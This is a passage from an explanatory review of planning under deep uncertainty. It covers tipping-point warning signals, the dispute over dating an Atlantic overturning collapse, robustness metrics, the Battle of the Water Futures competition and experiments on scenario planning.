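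Lakes respond quickly enough for researchers to test early warning signals. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers altered the food web of a whole lake, and variance and autocorrelation rose more than a year before the shift was complete. Oceans respond much more slowly. *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse* (Boulton, Allison and Lenton, 2014) found that the signals gave up to 250 years' warning in a climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring.

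Du Plessis and colleagues list the conditions these statistics depend on. The system must be changing slowly and steadily towards its tipping point, the random disturbances must be small and simple, and there must be plenty of good data. If any condition fails, the statistics can miss a shift or give a false alarm, and researchers often can't check whether the conditions hold.

### The dispute over the Atlantic

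The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation carries warm surface water north and returns cold water south at depth. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, estimated when it will collapse. Continuous measurements began only in 2004, so the study used an indirect measure going back to 1870: the surface temperature of part of the North Atlantic minus twice the global average.

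Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen assumed that the circulation is approaching the same type of tipping point as the one where the invented lake loses its clear state, and that whatever is pushing it there grows steadily. Under these assumptions, the square of the recovery rate falls in a straight line. If it had fallen from 9 to 6 in fifty years, for example, it would reach zero a hundred years later. Extending such a line gave a tipping date of 2057. Fitting the whole model gave 2065, with a 95 per cent interval of 2037 to 2109 (2025 to 2095 before a correction). They noted that this holds only if the model is approximately correct. When they subtracted the global average once instead of twice, the estimate moved to 2123.

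Ben-Yami, Morr and colleagues replied that such dates aren't reliable (*Uncertainties too large to predict tipping times of major Earth system components*, 2024). They simulated 10,000 records from a system that can't tip, and the Ditlevsens' method gave a tipping date for every one.

Ben-Yami and colleagues also questioned the data. Measurements from the nineteenth century are sparse, and the method used to fill the gaps pulls values towards the average, so the variance rises partly because later measurements are more complete. This is a serious problem because the Ditlevsens had found variance to be a more reliable warning than autocorrelation. Across other datasets and indirect measures, the estimated dates ranged from 2050 to infinity. Ben-Yami's team still thought the data showed a significant loss of stability, which is easier to detect than a date is to estimate.

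Other researchers also disagreed. *Probability Estimates of a 21st Century AMOC Collapse* (2024) used data from the southern edge of the Atlantic and estimated that the collapse would come in 2050, with a 10 to 90 per cent range of 2037 to 2064. *A new indicator for the AMOC strength still gives no indication* (2024) used different statistical methods and found no sign of an imminent collapse, but added that this doesn't rule one out. Shin, Oh and colleagues, including Ben-Yami, argued in *Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) that the circulation is approaching a tipping point.

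*Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time* (Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues, April 2026) makes the strongest argument against setting a date. Morr and colleagues replaced the Ditlevsens' equation with one that allows a tipping point but doesn't require it. The new equation fitted the data at least as well, and its best fit was a smooth decline with no tipping. When they applied the original method to records simulated from this smooth decline, it still gave tipping dates clustered around the middle of this century. Even under the original equation, removing one adjustable penalty widened the interval to 2042–2834.

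So a record like this one can't distinguish a circulation that is about to collapse from one that is weakening smoothly, and planners shouldn't rely on a date of 2065. But the circulation isn't necessarily safe. *Limited impact of Greenland meltwater on abruptness and reversibility* reports that none of the climate models in the last full assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change showed an abrupt collapse this century, but that the panel had less confidence in this finding than before.

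Specialists have since become more doubtful about the warnings themselves. MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation*, report on a June workshop of 61 experts. The participants broadly agreed that the circulation will weaken and that statistical early warnings are "not yet fit for purpose" in the real world. The 2024 reply, by contrast, had defended the signals as evidence of lost stability.

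Some researchers look for physical signs of a coming shift instead of statistical ones. In *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024) simulated a collapse of the Atlantic overturning circulation and found that the statistical signals depended on which years they analysed. They proposed monitoring the fresh water that the circulation carries across the Atlantic's southern boundary. *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026) describes another simulation, in which the Gulf Stream moved 219 kilometres north within two years, a few decades before the collapse. A jump that large would be much easier to notice than a rise in variance, but the real ocean may not behave like the simulation.

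### What a warning is worth

A warning can be useful without an exact date if forecasters know how often such warnings are right. Nobody can test a prediction that a system will tip at some unspecified time, so Du Plessis and colleagues want every forecast to cover a fixed period, which would let researchers count hits and false alarms.

Climate researchers have to do most of their counting of correct warnings and false alarms in simulations. *Predicting tipping points* (Lohmann, 2026) notes that they can't easily check their methods against past events, as researchers can with earthquakes or market crashes. The simulations must include systems that never tip. Otherwise they show only how often a warning comes before a shift, and not how often the same warning is a false alarm.

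Suppose that in simulations a warning precedes 80 per cent of shifts but also appears in 20 per cent of cases without one. If the city thought the chance of a shift was 5 per cent, the warning raises it to

0.05 × 0.8 ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 17 per cent.

That is just below the roughly 18 per cent at which Expandable replaces Keep. A city that started at 10 per cent would reach 31 per cent and build Expandable. The same warning can therefore lead to different reservoirs, depending on the starting probability, which the city still has to choose.

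The value of a warning also depends on what people can do with it. Du Plessis and colleagues point out that people don't need a warning to take an action that costs nothing and helps if the system tips, because they should take it anyway. When the action is expensive, false alarms waste money and make people less likely to believe the next warning. The warning must also come early enough for people to decide and act, as with any signpost and trigger.

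### Whether stationarity is dead

Hydrologists disagree about whether to keep using *stationary* models, whose statistics stay constant over time. Engineers use one whenever they estimate the size of a 1-in-100-year flood from old records and assume the estimate will still apply. In 2008 Christopher Milly and colleagues declared stationarity dead, arguing that climate change was altering rainfall and river flow so much that water planners should stop assuming it by default. They wanted planners to use probabilities that change over time, estimated with help from climate models.

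Alberto Montanari and Demetris Koutsoyiannis replied in 2014 that stationarity is immortal. In their view it is a property of models, not of rivers, and a stationary model can describe a river that changes a great deal. In the Markov-switching model, for example, the river changes regime but the chances of switching stay the same. A non-stationary model requires planners to know how the statistics will change. If they only extend a recent trend, they may make their forecasts worse.

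One alternative is a stationary model that allows for *persistence*, the tendency of wet or dry years to cluster over decades. The standard error of an average over n years is then

σ ÷ n^(1 − H),

where σ is the standard deviation of a single year. H is 0.5 if the years are independent and higher if they cluster. With H at 0.8, a hundred years of records determine the average flow only about as well as six independent years would. A planner can therefore be much less certain about the river without assuming any trend.

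This is a good remedy for overconfidence in a short record, but it still assumes the past and future come from the same process. Near Perth, the drier ground gives engineers a physical reason to expect less flow from the same rain, and they should take that into account. Without such a reason, a wide range based on persistence is easier to defend than a trend line.

### What planners can estimate

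A probability is easiest to justify for a shift that has happened many times before. Economists have many recessions to study, but a river may have only three dry spells on record. With so few, the city should report the whole range of estimates, not just the central one. A longer reconstruction from tree rings or data from a group of truly similar rivers could narrow that range.

If a model can produce a shift that nobody has seen, planners can use it to estimate a probability, but the estimate holds only if the model is right. Du Plessis and colleagues cite a simple model of the Atlantic in which the circulation has a 15 per cent chance of partly collapsing within a hundred years. *Key drivers of large scale changes in North Atlantic atmospheric and oceanic circulations* reports that abrupt cooling in the subpolar North Atlantic has a likelihood of 45.5 per cent in one generation of climate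 models and 36.4 per cent in the next. These figures equal five and four out of eleven, so they are probably the shares of models that produce the cooling. Like the shares of traces on the Colorado, they are probabilities only if each model deserves equal weight. Planners still have reason to take the cooling seriously, but not to treat 36.4 per cent as precise.

For a shift that no model includes, planners have no past switches to count and no simulations to run. Early-warning statistics may still help, because planners can use them without knowing the cause. But they work only if someone is monitoring the right quantity and the system approaches the shift slowly. Lohmann adds that slowing down alone doesn't reveal which state will follow. If the city's river showed such a signal, the engineers would have reason to trust their old records less, but they still wouldn't know how much water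 to plan for.

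## How the methods perform against each other

Researchers have tested many of these methods against each other, but mostly in computer models. An analyst simulates a large number of futures and measures how well each plan does. Such a test can show which plans do well in those futures, but not how they would do in one that nobody thought of.

### When measures of robustness agree

The rules for comparing plans led to different choices of reservoir for the invented city. *Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) examined how often such rules disagree in more realistic problems. It explains the disagreements by splitting each rule into three steps. The analyst first leaves each result as it is, turns it into regret, or marks it as a pass or a fail. The analyst then selects some or all of the scenarios, and finally combines the selected results into one number. Minimax regret,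 for example, uses regrets and selects only the largest. A simple average uses the unchanged results from every scenario, which amounts to treating all scenarios as equally likely.

To measure agreement, McPhail and colleagues checked whether two measures put each pair of plans in the same order. In the reservoir table, a simple average ranks Expandable first, Large second and Keep third. Minimax regret gives the same order, so the two measures agree on all three pairs. The worst-cost rule puts Large ahead of Expandable, so it agrees with the average on two of the three pairs, or 67 per cent.

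The researchers applied ten measures to 72 plans for Adelaide's water supply (125 scenarios), 19 ways of operating Lake Como in Italy (28 scenarios), and 11 flood-protection plans for a hypothetical Dutch river (3,000 scenarios). The table shows the agreement for four pairs of measures. Ranking plans at random would give about 50 per cent agreement.

| Measures compared | Adelaide: supply | Como: flooding | Como: irrigation | Dutch river: damage | Dutch river: deaths |
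| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average and minimax regret | 95% | 95% | 94% | 100% | 89% |
| Average and worst case | 41% | 95% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| Worst case and best case | 49% | 49% | 68% | 95% | 82% |
| Average and peakedness | 9% | 45% | 24% | 40% | 47% |

Minimax regret needs no probabilities, but it ranked the plans in these problems almost exactly as assigning equal probabilities would. A planner who chose it to avoid probabilities would therefore have changed the ranking very little. Even with 95 per cent agreement, though, the two measures could choose different best plans. Adelaide's 72 plans form 2,556 pairs, so the measures ordered about 130 pairs differently, and the top two plans could be one of those pairs.

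Agreement was low for the worst case in Adelaide because many of the plans did not meet demand in any year of the worst scenario, so the rule ranked them as equal. The invented city had a similar problem when an earthquake made every reservoir expensive. Peakedness and the average rank plans differently because peakedness describes the shape of the spread of a plan's results, and those results can be consistently bad.

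McPhail and colleagues describe satisficing, the kind of measure behind the Colorado River scores, but their agreement figures don't cover it. They also left out info-gap theory, which they, like Sniedovich, consider too local for deep uncertainty. All ten measures used the same scenarios, so the study doesn't show what happens when the mix of futures changes. *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)* (Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues, 2022) addresses that question by assessing how a plan's robustness changes with the distribution over the deep uncertainties.

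The choice of measure also matters for predicting what other people will do. The operator of Lake Como has to keep enough water for farmers without flooding the shore. Giuliani and Castelletti (2016), in *Is robustness really robust?*, simulated the operator's decisions in a changing climate under several definitions of robustness. When they assumed the wrong attitude to risk, they mispredicted the operator's future decisions and generally underestimated how well the system would perform. They recommend treating the definition of robustness as another uncertainty. The invented city needs this advice if it builds Expandable, because a later council will decide whether to enlarge the dam and may be more or less cautious than the present one. Kwakkel, Eker and Pruyt (2016), in *How robust is a robust policy?*, add that the best time to adapt a plan depends on how the planner defines robustness.

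### Low regret in the Swiss energy system

*Low-regret pathways for the energy transition under uncertainty* (Wiest, Turan and colleagues, November 2026) found that a different plan ranked best on each of three measures. The study modelled Switzerland's route to net zero emissions by 2050 in 1,000 scenarios, varying population, the economy, technology costs, import costs, behaviour, climate and the weather. The researchers computed the cheapest pathway for each scenario, grouped the results into 20 typical sequences and tested three of those sequences in every scenario.

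*Gas and carbon removal* keeps gas boilers in most homes and offsets their emissions. *Early electrification* switches to heat pumps sooner and builds solar panels in the Alps from 2035. *Late switch* follows the gas strategy until 2040 and then electrifies. The table gives their regrets in billions of Swiss francs.

| Strategy | Median | Average | Average of the worst 10% | Largest |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
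| Gas and carbon removal | 1.89 | 2.43 | 6.30 | 13.08 |
| Early electrification | 2.66 | 3.21 | 6.62 | 8.60 |
| Late switch | 2.80 | 2.97 | 5.46 | 11.60 |

Gas has the lowest average regret, and electrifying early is the best strategy under minimax regret. Late switch is the best strategy in only 7 per cent of scenarios, but it has the lowest average regret when each strategy is judged on its own worst tenth of scenarios. For all three strategies, average regret is only 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of the average cost of the whole transition, which is 505 billion francs.

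The model's fixed assumption about storing carbon dioxide abroad may matter more than the choice of measure. It assumes Switzerland can export any amount of captured carbon dioxide for storage at 100 francs a tonne, although the infrastructure doesn't exist yet. When Wiest and colleagues raised the price to 150 francs in their central scenario, gas boilers disappeared from the cheapest pathway by 2050. Making heat pumps 10 per cent cheaper to install had the same effect. The gas strategy has the lowest regret in 54 per cent of the 1,000 scenarios, but that result doesn't show how it would perform if storage abroad cost more.

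The study also supports plans that can change. When the researchers fixed only the path to 2035 and the system in 2050, and let the computer choose what happened in between, regret fell by about 40 per cent. However, the computer had information about each scenario's future when it made those choices, so real planners should expect a smaller reduction. The scenarios also contain no abrupt changes, such as a sudden loss of energy imports. A country that starts with high population growth, for example, keeps it until 2050.

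### Ways of searching for plans

Regret and satisficing can only rank the plans that someone has proposed. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, tested three ways for a computer to find good candidates. Their test case was a town that earns money by polluting a lake. The lake has a tipping point, and the town wants high earnings, low pollution, a good chance of staying below the tipping point, and few sudden changes in how much pollution it releases. Five quantities are uncertain, including how fast the lake cleans itself.

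A *single-scenario* search, the usual approach in many-objective Robust Decision Making, looks for plans that do well in one reference scenario. A *five-scenario* search repeats the process for four more scenarios in which the original plans did badly. A *robust* search tests each candidate in 50 scenarios from the start and favours plans that meet the town's standards in the most scenarios.

The researchers ran each search for three kinds of plan. One was a schedule of releases fixed in advance. The other two were rules that set releases according to the condition of the lake, one every ten years and the other every year. They tested all the resulting plans in the same 10,000 scenarios and pooled them. They kept a plan only if no other was at least as robust on every objective and more robust on at least one.

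| Search | Fixed schedule | Decision every ten years | Decision every year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-scenario | 1 of 90 survived | 2 of 48 | 6 of 110 |
| Five-scenario | 25 of 291 | 26 of 113 | 58 of 209 |
| Robust | 7 of 7 | 6 of 6 | 22 of 22 |

No plan from the robust search was worse than another plan in the pool, while the single-scenario search produced almost no plans that met this standard. The five-scenario search produced the most plans that met it, but also many that did not.

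The robust plans did worse in the reference scenario. Bartholomew and Kwakkel scored each group of plans by its *hypervolume*, which is larger when the group offers better combinations of the objectives. For fixed schedules, the single-scenario search scored 0.283 and the robust search 0.053. With a decision every year, the gap was smaller, at 0.361 against 0.237. But the robust search did better in one of the difficult scenarios, where its fixed schedules scored 0.454 and the single-scenario ones 0.329.

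Robust searches also need much more computation. For a fixed schedule, the single-scenario search evaluated the lake model 500,000 times, the five-scenario search 2.5 million times and the robust search 15 million times. Bartholomew and Kwakkel therefore recommend the five-scenario search for most problems. They would use the robust search only for fixed plans when robustness is clearly the priority.

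The single-scenario search was at a disadvantage because it started from a favourable scenario, which a planner could easily avoid doing. In that scenario, the lake removes 42 per cent of its pollution each year, close to the top of the possible range of 10 to 45 per cent. In the extra scenarios, it removes between 10 and 28 per cent. The result is therefore partly a warning against planning for an easy future, and a single-scenario search that started from a harder scenario might have done better.

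When the town decided every ten years, the five-scenario plans were more robust on pollution and on staying below the threshold than the plans from the robust search, which used 50 scenarios. Bartholomew and Kwakkel think the 50 scenarios probably made heavy pollution look safer than it was. The Colorado River scores had the same weakness.

The lake problem contains a regime shift, which makes it more relevant to the invented city than most tests. But every search used the correct equation for the lake and the correct range for each uncertain quantity, whereas Perth's engineers would have had a runoff equation that stopped working.

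### Comparing whole frameworks

Info-gap theory, Robust Decision Making and adaptive pathways are harder to compare, because the analyst has to make many choices in applying each one. In 2012, Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and colleagues applied info-gap theory and Robust Decision Making to the same climate policy problem and got similar but not identical recommendations. Lempert and Myles Collins had earlier compared Robust Decision Making with maximising expected utility and with a precautionary approach. According to McPhail and colleagues, all three gave similar results.

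In 2016 Jan Kwakkel, Marjolijn Haasnoot and Warren Walker compared Robust Decision Making with adaptive pathways and found that they complement each other. A planner can use the failure conditions from Robust Decision Making to draw a pathways map, so it may not make sense to rank the two methods.

Different frameworks tend to produce similar recommendations for the same problem, so a planner's choice of framework may not matter much. But the recommendations all come from the same model, so their agreement is not evidence that the model is right. The researchers who made these comparisons had also helped develop at least one of the methods they tested.

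Comparisons between separate studies are even less informative. *The Battle of the Water Futures* (Zanutto, Michalopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports that nobody has systematically tested the main approaches to planning water networks against each other. At best, researchers have used the same network but with different assumptions and scenarios.

### A competition with a secret future

Zanutto and colleagues set up a competition to fill this gap. Each team had to plan a fictional national water grid, modelled on the Netherlands, for 75 years, in three stages of 25 years. At each stage, the teams submitted a plan and the organisers simulated the next 25 years in a future they had kept secret. The teams then saw what had happened and revised their plans for the next stage.

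The organisers gave upper and lower limits for population growth but warned that a war or mass migration could push it outside them. Under the rules, a desalination plant that planners expected to finish in five years could take ten. The organisers also kept the ranking formula secret and said that its weights might change over time, as the public's priorities do.

Twelve teams presented their approaches in Cyprus in May 2026, according to *Picking our battles* (2026), a post by KWR, a Dutch water research institute that helped run the competition. The methods ranged from engineers' rules of thumb to autonomous AI agents. One of the agents came second, although its designers had to add a fair amount of custom engineering. Outsiders can't compare the methods in detail until the organisers publish the full scores and rankings in a later paper.

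KWR's main early lesson is that flexibility matters most. Some teams regretted building things they couldn't undo, and others found that extra infrastructure didn't always help. This fits the argument for plans designed to be changed, but it doesn't show that flexible plans scored higher.

KWR also calls predicting the future "a losing game", because teams that forecast inflation underestimated it 72 per cent of the time. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since an unbiased forecaster would underestimate inflation about half the time and the figure doesn't measure the size of the errors. The teams were also all forecasting the same simulated economy, so one period of unexpectedly high inflation would have led many of them to underestimate it at the same time.

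For the same reason, the final ranking should be interpreted with care. A team that built a lot of capacity could win because its method was good or because demand happened to grow in this particular future. The teams' skill and available time also affect the results. Water-Futures' *The Battle of the Water Futures* (2025) gave teams about three months for their first plan but only 18 days for the second, which favours methods that are quick to rerun. Running the same methods in many secret futures would separate luck from quality, and other researchers could do this if the organisers release their simulator as planned.

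The competition is still the best test of surprise among these comparisons, because the organisers wrote the future and separate teams made the plans. The teams could therefore face events that only the organisers had thought of, which can't happen when one analyst writes both the plans and the futures.

### How people use the advice

A method also has to improve the decisions of the people who use it. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which participants recommended a strategy for managing a fishery with several goals and a very uncertain future. Some participants saw forecasts with probabilities, and others saw a set of alternative scenarios. Those who saw scenarios chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures more often than those who saw forecasts.

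This suggests that scenarios make people choose more cautiously, but it doesn't show that they choose better. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, a project description from the Center for Climate Systems Research, says the researchers wanted to measure how often people found the successful adaptive strategy, which it calls the "right" decision. Because the fishery is hypothetical, the researchers decide what counts as right. If bad futures were very unlikely, a participant who trusted the forecast and chose a less robust strategy might have done better on average.

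Phadnis (2017) searched the literature for experiments on whether scenario planning affects managers' judgement and found only three, all of which used students. Two tested whether scenarios make people more or less confident, and reached opposite conclusions. In the third, people who used scenarios were less influenced by how a problem was worded and rated their own decisions more highly. A separate field study linked scenario planning to faster company growth, but growing companies may have more time and money for planning.

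### Checking plans against real events

None of these comparisons checks a plan against what later happened. *Looking back on looking forward*, by Lempert, Hallsworth and colleagues, reviews evaluations of scenario planning for the European Environment Agency. Reviews of plans in use, such as the one for the Thames Estuary, also compare expectations with events. In the Thames review, the Environment Agency found that it had allowed too little time to plan the downstream work. No simulation based on its original estimate would have revealed this. But London has only one plan, so the review can't show whether another method would have produced a better one.

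Researchers could get closer to an answer by testing the methods on old records. They could use each method to choose a reservoir from only the data available in 1970, then calculate the cost under the flows that followed. Testing one river would prove little, because a method that always recommends the largest reservoir would do well near Perth but waste money on a river that never changed. Testing all the catchments in the Australian study of river shifts, about half of which shifted, would reveal false alarms as well as missed shifts. The researchers would have to hide the names of the rivers and the dates of the records so that nobody could design a method around what they already knew had happened.
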